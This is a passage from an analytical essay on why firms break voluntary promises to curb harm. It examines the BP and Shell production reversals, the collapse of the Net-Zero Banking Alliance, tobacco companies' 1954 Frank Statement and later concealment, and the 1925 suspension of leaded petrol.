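BP could also meet its aim by selling oilfields. In 2020 it completed the sale of its Alaskan fields to a private company, Hilcorp, which continued to pump oil from them. A sale like this lowers the seller's output without reducing the world's, because the buyer replaces close to 100% of it. Even if BP had stopped all the production it planned to give up, and nobody had replaced it, world oil and gas production would have fallen by less than 1%.

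Looney gave climate change as a reason for the plan, but he also had commercial reasons. The pandemic had cut demand for oil, and he wrote that it had made the company more convinced of its new direction. On the day of the announcement, BP (2020) reported a quarterly loss of $6.7 billion, mainly because it had lowered its long-term price assumptions and written off exploration projects. It also halved its dividend. BP no longer expected to make much money from some of the production it was giving up, and Looney promised investors that the remaining production would be of higher quality and better able to withstand low prices.

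Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 drove up oil and gas prices. In February 2023 BP announced a profit of $27.7 billion for 2022, more than double its 2021 profit, and reduced its planned production cut from 40% to 25%. S&P Global's *BP to spend up to $16 bil more by 2030* (2023) reported that BP also raised its price forecasts for oil and gas. Looney argued that the world needed energy to be secure and affordable as well as low-carbon. BP planned to spend up to $8 billion more on oil and gas by 2030 and up to $8 billion more on cleaner businesses, so it had not yet given up on its wider strategy.

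In *Growing shareholder value* (2025), BP announced that its production would grow to between 2.3 and 2.5 million barrels a day in 2030. It raised annual spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion and cut planned spending on cleaner businesses by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. In a footnote, BP retired every aim and target first announced on 4 August 2020. Murray Auchincloss, who had replaced Looney as chief executive, told investors that BP had gone "too far, too fast".

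| Date of plan | Planned output in 2030 (million barrels a day) | Change from 2019 | Average oil price, latest full year | BP's latest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 1.5 | −40% | $64 (2019) | Quarterly loss of $6.7 billion |
| February 2023 | About 2.0 | −25% | $101 (2022) | Annual profit of $27.7 billion |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 | −4% to −12% | $81 (2024) | Annual profit of $8.9 billion |

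Oil prices had fallen well below their 2019 average by the time BP made its first plan, and they averaged only about $42 a barrel in 2020. In the two-firm example in section 1, the threshold above which a firm will stop alone falls from 25 to 12.5 if a slump halves its earnings, and rises to 50 if a boom doubles them. A promise made in a slump is therefore weak evidence of what a firm will do in a boom.

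Oil prices alone cannot explain the 2025 decision, because oil was cheaper then than when BP first weakened its plan. By 2025 investors were more concerned that BP's shares had done much worse than those of Shell and ExxonMobil. At that year's annual meeting, Auchincloss acknowledged a "valuation gap" between BP and its competitors and promised to close it (BP, 2025). The activist investment fund Elliott had bought a stake of nearly 5% and was pressing for lower costs and less spending on renewable energy. But news of the stake came out less than three weeks before the new strategy, and BP's chair said the board had worked on the change for the previous year. Elliott probably pushed BP further in a direction it had already chosen.

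BP had also made expensive mistakes, including large write-downs on offshore wind, and had taken a charge of about $24 billion when it gave up its Rosneft stake in 2022. A better-run company might have kept its promise for longer, but it would still have had to explain to shareholders why it was giving up profitable oil while its competitors were not.

BP gave up its planned slowdown in production but mostly kept its promise to cut emissions from its own operations. By 2025 it had cut these emissions by about 38% from their 2019 level, well beyond its target of 20%, although some of the reduction came from selling assets. It loosened its 2030 target only slightly, from a 50% cut to between 45% and 50%. These emissions come from running wells, refineries and offices, and they are far smaller than those from burning the fuel that BP sells. Cutting them is a safeguard that lets BP sell as many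 barrels as before.

BP's reversal was at least public. Many companies' climate targets expire without any announcement, as a statistical study discussed in section 8 found.

### Shell and the Dutch courts

In February 2021 Shell said that its oil production had peaked in 2019 and would fall by 1 to 2% a year until 2030. In June 2023, under a new chief executive, Wael Sawan, it decided to keep output steady instead. Shell argued that it had already made the planned reduction, but it had done so largely by selling its fields in the Permian Basin of Texas to ConocoPhillips, which kept them in production.

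Shell had also promised to cut the carbon intensity of the energy it sold (emissions per unit of energy) by 20% by 2030 and 45% by 2035. In March 2024 it changed the 2030 target to 15–20% and dropped the 2035 target, citing uncertainty about the pace of the energy transition. A year later it announced plans to increase total oil and gas production by about 1% a year. Even the original targets did not guarantee lower emissions, because Shell could reduce its carbon intensity by selling more gas and electricity alongside the same amount of oil.

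In May 2021 a district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030, in a case brought by the environmental group Milieudefensie. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions, but found too little scientific basis for requiring a particular percentage from one company. It also objected to imposing a cut on one firm alone, because Shell could comply by no longer reselling fuel produced by others, and other traders would replace it in that business.

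### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021, 43 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance with the backing of the United Nations. Members pledged to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030, beginning with the most polluting industries. They chose their own targets and did not promise to stop lending to oil companies. At its largest, the alliance had more than 140 members, including the six biggest US banks.

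In theory, an alliance of banks reduces the problem of replacement, because a borrower turned away by one member cannot easily go to another that has made the same promise. But the borrower can still go to a bank outside the alliance or sell bonds, and members had wide latitude to keep lending under their promises.

*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used records of bank lending in the euro area and neighbouring countries to compare banks that had made net zero commitments with banks that had not. The committed banks reduced lending to the industries they had targeted, but the other banks reduced theirs by about as much, so the decline could not be credited to the pledges. Companies were also no more likely to set their own climate targets after their bank had made a commitment.

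Political opposition in the United States began soon after the alliance was founded. In October 2022, 19 Republican state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest banks about their membership in the alliance. Texas had passed a law against doing public business with financial companies that boycott the oil industry, and it began to review whether alliance members could still underwrite its bonds. Republicans in Congress accused climate alliances of collusion.

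Critics argued on antitrust grounds that competing banks had agreed to restrict credit to a lawful industry, which would amount to a group boycott. The alliance's defenders answered that each bank set its own targets and made its own lending decisions. No court settled the question. A stronger agreement would have been more vulnerable to an antitrust challenge, because a binding promise by every large bank to refuse certain borrowers is much closer to a boycott than a set of individual targets.

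Goldman Sachs left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance in December 2024, a month after Donald Trump won the presidential election, and the other five large US banks had followed by early January. Canada's biggest banks left later that month, and several Japanese banks left in the spring. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to loosen the requirement to align their lending with 1.5°C of warming. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer anyway, and the alliance closed in October.

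Many of the departing banks said they would keep their own climate targets, but Wells Fargo abandoned its main ones within three months. The departures came in clusters, which fits the assurance game in section 1. Lost confidence does not fully explain the collapse, however, because US banks also faced a political penalty for belonging to the alliance, whatever their competitors did.

The financial reward for belonging had also shrunk. Funds with an environmental or social focus attracted about $485 billion in 2021 but lost $82 billion in 2025, according to Raimonde and Maxwell (2026), in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*. They describe a similar change among technology companies. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft all have net zero goals, but their emissions are rising sharply as they build data centres. Anthropic and OpenAI had made no such pledge by August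 2026 and had not disclosed their emissions, though both were preparing to do so because a California law requires it.

### What has reduced emissions

The record is better than these reversals suggest. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement, the world was heading for roughly 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. Under current policies, it is heading for 2.7 or 2.8°C. Britain's emissions are now less than half their 1990 level, and the European Union's are more than a third lower. These improvements are some evidence that climate pledges have had an effect.

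Part of the improvement in the projections comes from better data and methods. UNEP's estimate of warming under national pledges fell by about 0.3°C between 2024 and 2025, and Inside Climate News reported that a third of that drop came from a change in UNEP's method. Climate Action Tracker judges that climate action has essentially stalled for five years, as retreat in some countries has offset progress in others. Most of the improvement since Paris therefore came in the first half of the period.

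Cheap clean energy accounts for much of the real progress. The cost of electricity from new solar farms has fallen by about 90% since 2010, and the price of batteries by a similar amount. The Global Carbon Project finds that solar and wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause. About half of the avoided emissions are in China. The estimate compares actual emissions with those of a world that met the same demand without these technologies, so it measures their effect but doesn't explain why people adopted them.

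Governments played a large part in that. From 2000 Germany guaranteed producers of solar power a price well above the market rate, which created demand for panels long before they were competitive, and China later subsidised the factories that made them cheaply. Norway exempted electric cars from its heavy purchase taxes, and by 2025 about 19 in 20 new cars sold there were electric. Once a clean product is cheaper than the dirty one, however, people buy it without a subsidy, even if they don't care about the climate.

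A cheap substitute also makes it easier for a producer to stop. If the substitute cuts earnings in section 1's example from 10 a unit to 2, a firm will stop on its own once it bears more than 5% of the harm, instead of 25%. Other producers are less likely to replace its output, because customers who lose one petrol supplier can buy an electric car instead of going to another supplier.

Researchers can measure the effect of a carbon price more directly, because some countries and companies pay it and others do not. Britain introduced an additional carbon tax on power stations in 2013. Marion Leroutier's *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization* (2022) compared Britain with a "synthetic" Britain, a combination of other European countries weighted to match Britain's emissions before the tax. Over the five years after the tax began, Britain's emissions were on average 20 to 26% lower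 than the synthetic ones. Other British policies may explain some of the gap, but Leroutier's checks suggest the tax caused at least part of it. Britain closed its last coal-fired power station in 2024.

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) used a similar approach for French manufacturers. The European Union's carbon market covers only plants above a certain size, so the researchers could compare companies that had to buy permits with similar ones that did not. The regulated companies cut their emissions by 14 to 16% more than the others, with no sign that they had shrunk or moved production elsewhere.

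Researchers cannot apply this method to the Paris Agreement as a whole because nearly every country joined, leaving no suitable group of non-members for comparison. Countries that set ambitious targets also tend to be those where voters already favour climate policy and clean energy is already growing, so simply comparing them with less ambitious countries would overstate the targets' effect.

Pledges can still matter if they lead to laws. In October 2018 the British government asked its statutory climate advisers what the Paris Agreement required, and in June 2019 Parliament wrote their answer, net zero by 2050, into law. Also in 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the Netherlands to cut its emissions to at least 25% below the 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied on human rights law, but they based the size of the cut partly on what industrial countries had repeatedly acknowledged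 was necessary in international climate talks. The government responded by closing one coal-fired power station early and restricting the others, and the country narrowly reached the target with the help of the pandemic.

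## Cigarettes: the 1954 promise to put health first

Cigarette makers promised more than the oil companies and banks in section 3. In 1954 they said they put people's health above everything else in their business, and an executive at one company said it would close at once if it knew its product was harmful. Both promises can be checked against company documents, court records and seventy years of health statistics.

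### The evidence and the Frank Statement

In 1950, researchers in the United States and Britain each found a strong link between smoking and lung cancer by comparing patients with and without the disease. In the British study, by Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill, 2 of 649 men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. Such comparisons cannot rule out that some other difference between smokers and non-smokers caused the cancer. But in late 1953, Ernst Wynder and his colleagues reported that they had painted cigarette tar on the backs of mice and that 44% had developed cancer.

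That December the presidents of Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson, Lorillard and American Tobacco met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response. They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, and on 4 January 1954 they published a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers". It ran in 448 newspapers in 258 cities and reached an estimated 43 million people. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored it, according to *TIRC Announced*, a note in the industry's archived papers. Liggett & Myers was the only large manufacturer that did not sign.

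In the text reproduced in Frontline's *A Frank Statement*, the companies called the mouse experiments inconclusive but said that nobody should lightly dismiss serious medical research. They added, as printed in Salem, Oregon's Statesman (1954), that critics had blamed tobacco for practically every disease over 300 years and had abandoned each charge for lack of evidence. They said they believed their products were not harmful to health. They promised to pay for research into "all phases of tobacco use and health", put a respected scientist in charge of it, and cooperate closely with public health officials. They called their responsibility for people's health "paramount to every other consideration in our business".

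The companies did not say what they would do if the research showed that cigarettes were harmful. SourceWatch's *The Frank Statement Original Draft* describes a surviving earlier draft with some passages crossed out. Before publication, the companies removed that draft's pledge never to sell a product shown to cause serious disease.

### Weissman's promise

George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, said in a 1954 speech that if the company had "any thought or knowledge" that it was selling something harmful to consumers, "we would stop business tomorrow". An online biography, *George Weissman*, quotes a different version from the same year, in which the company would "voluntarily go out of business" if any of its leaders believed the product was harmful. The two wordings probably come from separate speeches, since he made the promise more than once that year.

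Weissman may have meant it, since many tobacco executives in 1954 expected further research to clear their product. His condition was also easy to meet, because even a "thought" that cigarettes were harmful would have been enough. But he left Philip Morris to judge the evidence, and a company that has promised to close if it finds its product harmful has a strong reason to avoid that finding.

In January 1964 the Surgeon General, the US government's leading spokesman on public health, published a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men. SourceWatch's *Countering the 1964 U.S. Surgeon General's Report on Smoking* quotes a confidential memo in which Weissman dismissed the report as a "propaganda blast". He was the company's chairman and chief executive from 1979 to 1984, according to SourceWatch's *George Weissman*, so he had the authority to keep his promise long after most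 scientists considered the matter settled.

Another Philip Morris vice-president, James Bowling, renewed the promise in 1972, saying "if our product is harmful, we'll stop making it". In 1976 he said the company could eliminate any ingredient found to be hazardous, but that nobody had ever identified one. In 1999 Philip Morris acknowledged on its website an overwhelming scientific consensus that smoking causes disease, then told financial regulators that this was not an admission. In late 2000 it said it agreed with the consensus, but it kept selling cigarettes.

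### What the companies' scientists wrote

Company scientists had been reporting the danger of smoking for decades. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm the link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. After his review, the gap between what companies said privately and publicly widened.

| Period | In private | In public |
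|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | A British American Tobacco scientist reported that all but one of the experts he met in North America believed smoking causes lung cancer | Weissman said there was "not one shred of conclusive evidence" for a link |
| 1962–63 | Alan Rodgman of R.J. Reynolds called the evidence against smoking "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant" | R.J. Reynolds told a schoolteacher that medical science had not shown smoking to cause any human disease |
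| 1970–71 | Philip Morris's research director wrote that the industry wanted evidence it believed would contradict the link | Philip Morris's chairman said "we do not believe that cigarettes are hazardous" |
| 1978 | A Lorillard scientist wrote that the smoking habit "can never be safe" | A Philip Morris publication said that cigarettes had "never been proven unsafe" |

Some of these pairs come from different companies, and executives did not necessarily read what chemists wrote. Scientists also had real disagreements in the 1950s. In *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.*, Judge Gladys Kessler (2006) found that scientists reached no consensus until 1964, but that the companies privately recognised the growing evidence before then. Section 1's definition of known harm requires good evidence but not consensus. By that standard, R.J. Reynolds knew of the harm from about 1953. Philip Morris knew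 by 1961 at the latest, when its research director, Helmut Wakeham, told managers that practically every class of compound in smoke included carcinogens.

### Keeping the question open

The companies set up the research body they had promised, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, and funded it for 45 years. Philip Morris USA's *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argues in the Council's defense that it gave more than $300 million to nearly 1,200 scientists, who produced at least 6,400 publications. The brief adds that a board of outside scientists chose the projects, that grantees could publish whatever they found, and that the Surgeon General's reports cited their work hundreds of times.

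But much of this research had little to do with whether smoking causes disease. Clarence Cook Little, the Council's first scientific director, testified in 1960 that the Council had not studied tobacco smoke because nobody had proved that smoke causes cancer. In a 1989 survey of the Council's grantees, only about one in six said their work concerned smoking and health. Most grantees believed that smoking causes serious disease, though the Council never said so.

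The grants could therefore be honest and still help the companies. As long as research continued, the companies could call the danger an open question and tell smokers to wait for the answer. In 1972 Fred Panzer, a vice-president of the Tobacco Institute, which lobbied for the companies, described the industry's strategy over nearly 20 years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". Oil companies later used similar methods.

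Lawyers also had reason to control research, since any finding of harm could help a smoker win a lawsuit. In February 1964 Wakeham urged the industry to drop its "past reticence" about medical research and produce evidence that its products were not harmful. Even this proposal angered Philip Morris's general counsel, Paul Smith, according to Mother Jones' *1964 The scientist and the lawyer* (1996). The companies also financed "special projects" and separate accounts through which their lawyers directed research. The Department of Justice's Supreme Court brief, *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, described this research as designed to produce favourable results. The companies cited the scientists as independent without revealing who had paid them.

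The companies had also agreed in 1953 not to compete by suggesting that one brand was less dangerous than another, as the D.C. Circuit's *USA v. Council for Tobacco Research, et al* (2009) recounts. Competition might otherwise have rewarded a company for making a safer cigarette, or at least for warning smokers about its rivals' products. But such a warning would have frightened smokers in general. Unlike drivers, who still need fuel after they learn about global warming, smokers who learn about lung cancer have a personal reason to quit, so each tobacco company gained directly from the others' silence.

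The agreement did not prevent companies from advertising filters and low-tar brands to worried smokers. These brands offered little protection, because people who smoked them took deeper or more frequent puffs to get the same nicotine. The companies were selling them as a safeguard even though their own research had shown this by the early 1970s, as the D.C. Circuit notes.

The companies denied that they had held back safer products. They pointed to federal rules against unproven health claims and to the large sums they had spent on new designs. They also said they had told a member of President Johnson's cabinet in 1968 that they would share any method of making a safer cigarette. Kessler partly agreed, finding that the government had not proved that the companies deliberately kept feasible, less hazardous designs off the market.

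### Liggett breaks with the others

Liggett joined the common effort in the 1960s and was the first company to leave it. By the mid-1990s it had only about 2% of the US market, and one large court defeat could have ruined it. Its owner, Bennett LeBow, settled in 1996 with several states suing to recover the cost of treating sick smokers, and in March 1997 with many more. Liggett admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, put a warning about addiction on its packets, and agreed to help the states against the other manufacturers. It also offered them internal papers, including records of meetings where the companies' lawyers had planned their joint defence. The other companies went to court to block the release of these papers.

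The industry had long feared a break of this kind. The Tobacco Institute's executive committee had warned that if any company acted out of self-interest, "obvious vulnerability would be the result". After Liggett's admission, the other companies had to explain why they still disputed what a competitor with access to much of the same evidence had accepted. Other revelations came from a former law firm employee, who had leaked thousands of pages from Brown & Williamson in 1994, and from Minnesota's lawsuit, which forced the companies to disclose millions more.

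Liggett kept selling cigarettes, and its admission protected its business. Under the national settlement that followed in 1998, it owed the states nothing on sales up to about 1.65% of the US market, which helped it undercut larger rivals. Liggett had fully acknowledged the harm and broken with its competitors, but it did not consider the harm a reason to stop.

### The settlement and the racketeering case

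In November 1998 the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states, which dropped their lawsuits. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, and to close the Council for Tobacco Research and the Tobacco Institute. They immediately raised wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack, so smokers paid much of the settlement. Making cigarettes remained very profitable.

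The federal government sued separately in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly to fight organised crime. Judge Kessler heard the case without a jury over nine months. In August 2006 she ruled that the companies had conspired for more than 50 years to deceive the public about the dangers of smoking and second-hand smoke, the addictiveness of nicotine, the supposed benefits of low-tar cigarettes and their marketing to young people. She wrote that they "suppressed research" and "destroyed documents", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. She had already fined Philip Morris $2.75 million because 11 executives had failed to preserve evidence, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*. The company said they had deleted emails by accident.

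The companies argued that they had made their 1954 research promises sincerely and kept them. Their brief noted that the government's own historian, Allan Brandt, had accepted under cross-examination that the key agreement in December 1953 was to do good, independent science. They also said that former employees who testified against them wanted revenge for being dismissed, and that the 1998 settlement already prevented the companies from repeating the alleged frauds. Kessler rejected this last argument because the companies had not fully complied with the settlement and were still making misleading statements at the time of the trial.

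On appeal, the companies raised legal objections but did not challenge Kessler's findings of fact. The D.C. Circuit upheld most of the judgment in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it in 2010.

The judgment penalized the companies for deception, but selling cigarettes remained legal. An earlier appeal ruling had prevented Kessler from making the companies surrender past profits. She ordered them to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrections. The companies contested the wording of the corrections for years. The corrections did not reach packets until 2018 or shops until 2023, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group that took part in the case.

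### What reduced smoking

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 10% did in 2024. Better information explains part of the decline. In January 1954, 41% of Americans told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and by 1999 the figure was 92%. But many people who knew the risk were addicted, and governments had to do more than inform them.

Price has the best-measured effect. In rich countries, a 10% price rise typically cuts cigarette consumption by about 4%. The 45-cent increase in 1998 raised the average price of a pack by roughly a fifth, so it should have cut consumption by about 8%. US sales fell by 6 to 10% the following year, depending on the measure. Taxes also work by raising prices, and litigation seems to have reduced smoking largely in the same way.

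Smoke-free rules also reduce smoking. In 2002 Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz pooled 26 studies of workplaces that had banned smoking. They found that the share of employees who smoked fell by 3.8 percentage points, and that those who still smoked had about three fewer cigarettes a day. These figures may overstate the effect of a general law if the first employers to ban smoking had staff who were already keen to quit.

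Advertising limits have a more mixed record. When Congress took cigarette advertisements off television and radio in 1971, most of the anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had aired to balance them disappeared too, and consumption per person rose slightly over the next two years. Comparisons between countries suggest that comprehensive bans reduce smoking but partial bans achieve little, because companies move their spending elsewhere. Nobody can divide the decline in smoking precisely among these measures because they overlapped, and e-cigarettes have replaced some smoking in recent years.

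No major manufacturer halted sales, but the pharmacy chain CVS stopped selling tobacco in September 2014, giving up about $2 billion a year, less than 2% of its revenue. CVS researchers later estimated that total cigarette sales fell by about 1% over the next eight months in states where the chain had a large share of the pharmacy market. Many customers bought their cigarettes elsewhere, but those purchases did not fully replace CVS's lost sales. CVS could afford to stop much more easily than a company that sold little besides tobacco.

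Tobacco still kills more than 7 million people a year, including about 1.6 million non-smokers exposed to second-hand smoke, according to the World Health Organization. Philip Morris International, which became a separate business in 2008 and sells the company's brands outside the United States, shipped more than 600 billion cigarettes in 2024. In 2021 its chief executive, Jacek Olczak, said it would stop selling cigarettes in Britain within ten years and urged the government to ban them.

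## Leaded petrol: a suspension of sales that lasted about a year

Unlike the large cigarette makers, the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which supplied the lead additive for American petrol, took its product off the market. It suspended sales in May 1925, after a series of deaths among the workers who made the additive, while a government committee studied whether the additive also endangered the public. Sales resumed in 1926, and most American petrol contained lead for the next half century.

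### Why refiners added lead

An engine gets more work out of its fuel if it compresses the mixture of petrol and air harder before igniting it. With the ordinary petrol of the 1920s, high compression made the mixture burn too violently, which drivers heard as a "knock". Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors (GM) and president of Ethyl, described the search for a remedy in the US Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925). His team found that iodine stopped the knock if it made up about 3% of the fuel, and aniline if it made up about 2%. In December 1921 they tested tetraethyl lead, a liquid that dissolves in petrol, and found that one part in 1,300 was enough. Kettering expected that engines designed for the new fuel could be at least 50% more efficient.

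Ethyl alcohol also prevented knock, but it had to make up 10 to 20% of the fuel, while a penny's worth of tetraethyl lead treated a gallon. According to *Ethyl*, Kovarik's (2005) history of the additive, GM's researchers chose lead because they thought it would make more money. In 1923 Thomas Midgley, who ran the experiments, calculated that it could earn about $36 million a year. GM and Standard Oil of New Jersey, a forerunner of ExxonMobil, set up the Ethyl company in 1924 to sell the additive. The chemical company DuPont, which owned part of GM, manufactured it.

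### Warnings and deaths

Doctors had long known that lead accumulates in the body and poisons it. In October 1922, four months before leaded petrol went on sale, the chemist William Mansfield Clark warned the Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General asked DuPont whether anyone had considered the danger to the public. Midgley replied that the companies had considered it very seriously but had no experimental data.

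GM then paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. *A 'Gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) shows how the companies gradually took control of what the bureau could publish. The first contract, in 1923, left the bureau fairly free to report its conclusions. By August 1924, the bureau needed Ethyl's approval to publish anything.

Concentrated tetraethyl lead is far more dangerous than treated petrol because it passes through the skin and attacks the brain. Workers called DuPont's plant at Deepwater, New Jersey, the "House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. Seven workers died at Deepwater and at GM's plant in Dayton, Ohio, between September 1923 and the autumn of 1924. In September 1924, DuPont engineers visited Standard Oil's new works at Bayway, New Jersey, and found its safety precautions "grossly inadequate". In late October,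 five of the 49 workers there died within days, and 35 others became seriously ill. Kovarik puts the final death toll at Bayway at seven.

Midgley blamed the workers for ignoring instructions. At a press conference he washed his hands in the additive to show it was safe, although he had taken a long holiday the year before to recover from lead poisoning. The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its test animals showed no sign of harm. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on industrial lead poisoning, objected that the bureau had kept the cages well ventilated and had not let lead dust build up. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned the fuel.

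By the definition in section 1, the companies knew about the harm to workers before the Bayway disaster, but harm to the public was still only a well-founded suspicion.

### The suspension and the committee's study

Ethyl stopped distributing the additive on 5 May 1925, according to the US Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926). Rosner and Markowitz date the decision to the end of a conference on 20 May, but a DuPont manager said at that conference that production had already stopped at Ethyl's request.

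Surgeon General Hugh Cumming, who had called the conference, told attendees that no federal law would let his service restrict the additive even if it proved harmful. The halt was therefore voluntary, although the local bans and months of alarming headlines had made it less of a sacrifice. Ethyl also had no competitor selling tetraethyl lead, so it had little reason to fear being replaced, the risk that made stopping alone so damaging in section 1's example.

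At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson estimated that a person in heavy traffic would inhale about half a milligram of lead in ten hours. An authority he cited thought that one milligram a day would almost certainly cause poisoning. Henderson wanted companies to prove such a substance harmless before selling it. Robert Kehoe, a doctor whom Ethyl's backers had hired to study their workers, promised that sales would end "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, but said that the industry should not give up so valuable a material "on the basis of opinions". His promise left the company's critics to prove the danger.

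The conference asked Cumming to appoint seven medical and scientific experts, who would use only public money and report by January if possible. With so little time, the committee decided to examine men who had already been using leaded petrol in south-western Ohio. Some customers there still had stocks of the additive and kept using them during the suspension.

| Men examined | Number | Signs of lead in the body |
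|---|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary petrol | 36 | 12% had "stippled" red blood cells, a sign of lead absorption |
| Drivers using leaded petrol | 77 | Practically the same |
| Garage and petrol workers, ordinary petrol | 21 | Slightly more than in drivers |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded petrol | 57 | More again, especially with heavy exposure |
| Workers in two factories with heavy lead dust | 61 | Over 90% had stippled cells |

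The doctors who examined the men did not know which of them had used leaded petrol. They found no clear symptoms of lead poisoning in any of the drivers or garage workers. The committee thought that leaded petrol had probably caused the extra lead in the garage workers who handled it, but that the amount was too small to make them ill. In January 1926 it reported that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that the states regulated the fuel.

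The committee acknowledged that it had studied few people and that the typical man had used leaded petrol for only about two years. It warned that longer experience might show that even slight storage of lead in the body caused chronic disease, and that wider use might create dangers it had not seen. It said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

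The study had other weaknesses. It included no women or children. The two groups of drivers worked in the same city and breathed much the same street air, so the similarity between them was poor evidence that exhaust fumes were harmless. Leaded petrol on sale in Cincinnati, where some of the garage workers were employed, contained less than 60% of the lead that the government's proposed rules would allow. One committee member used a test by Ethyl's own laboratory to estimate the public's exposure. The test suggested that 70% of the lead stayed in the engine. Kovarik points out that this could be true only for a while, because lead cannot accumulate in an engine indefinitely.

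Leaded petrol returned to sale in 1926. *Ethyl Gas* (Sparks, 1926), published that September in the communist newspaper the Daily Worker, mocked the large signs at Standard Oil stations announcing that Ethyl was back. New York City kept its ban for more than three years in all, but within a decade nearly all American petrol contained lead.

### Kehoe's rule

The government did not continue the research. In 1928 Kehoe wrote that, since the committee had found no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies, supervised by the Public Health Service. He was already doing such studies by then. *An Appraisal of the Lead Hazards Associated with the Distribution and Use*, a paper on leaded petrol by Kehoe, Thamann and Cholak, describes investigations going back to 1924, which their laboratory had reported to Ethyl. Kehoe was simultaneously Ethyl's medical director, a professor at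 the University of Cincinnati and head of its Kettering Laboratory.

The principle he had defended at the conference, that a product may stay on sale until someone proves that it does harm, became known as Kehoe's rule. The rule can work if independent scientists are looking for harm. But for about 40 years, Kehoe's laboratory did most of the research on lead and health, and the industry paid for it. Hardly anyone else was in a position to find a danger that his team did not.

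Kehoe argued that lead was a natural part of the human body, that the body could get rid of it, and that it did no damage below a threshold. He based the threshold on experiments in which volunteers ate or breathed measured doses of lead, sometimes for years. For adults it was 80 micrograms (millionths of a gram) per decilitre of blood, roughly the level at which a doctor could see symptoms. This made subtler damage hard to discover, since anyone below the threshold counted as healthy. To show that lead was natural, he pointed to its presence in people who had never worked with it, but by then those people were exposed to lead from petrol, paint and pipes.

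The industry also discouraged researchers who might have disagreed. In 1943 the paediatrician Randolph Byers reported behaviour problems in 20 children who had survived lead poisoning. Lead companies offered him research money and, when he refused it, threatened to sue. In 1959 the Public Health Service accepted a request to put a third more lead in each gallon of petrol, although its advisers regretted that it had never carried out the studies recommended in 1926.

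### Patterson's challenge and the end of leaded petrol

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, was measuring lead in meteorites to calculate the age of the earth when he found that lead from the air, water and even his own hair was contaminating his samples. After building a much cleaner laboratory, he realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern pollution for the natural level. In 1965 he published an estimate that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times as much lead as it naturally would. *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*, a 2025 review, gives a range of 100 to 2,600 times for the years of peak use.

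Patterson had shown that typical levels of lead were not natural, which removed one of the main reasons for thinking them safe. He had much less evidence that these levels made people ill. Kehoe, who reviewed Patterson's article before publication, called it "an example of how wrong one can be" but recommended publishing it so that others could demolish it. The two men gave opposing evidence to a Senate committee in 1966. Patterson lost research funding, and oil company representatives on his university's board of visitors pressed for his dismissal.

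The law that finally threatened leaded petrol, the Clean Air Act of 1970, was mainly about other pollutants. It required carmakers to cut three kinds of emission by 90%. GM, which had sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, planned to do this with catalytic converters, which lead ruins. New cars therefore needed unleaded petrol, regardless of lead's effects on health.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also wanted to limit lead to protect health. It first proposed a rule in 1972, taking the view that the act allowed prudent measures without irrefutable proof of harm. Few scientists were willing to support the proposal in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*. Ethyl sued and won in 1974. In 1976 the full appeals court reversed that decision and ended Kehoe's rule for leaded petrol, at least in law, by ruling that the EPA could act as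 a precaution without proving actual harm.

The average gallon of petrol contained 2.2 grams of lead in 1973. The limit fell to 0.1 grams in 1986, and a complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996. In the two decades to 1996, average blood lead in young American children fell from 16.5 to 3.6 micrograms per decilitre. Manufacturers were also removing lead from paint and food cans, so petrol does not account for the whole decline.

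Other countries followed at different speeds. *Lessons from the removal of lead from gasoline* recounts that the additive maker Octel fought the change in New Zealand with newspaper advertisements headed "Unleaded petrol and cancer". Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021. Many small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

### The estimated damage

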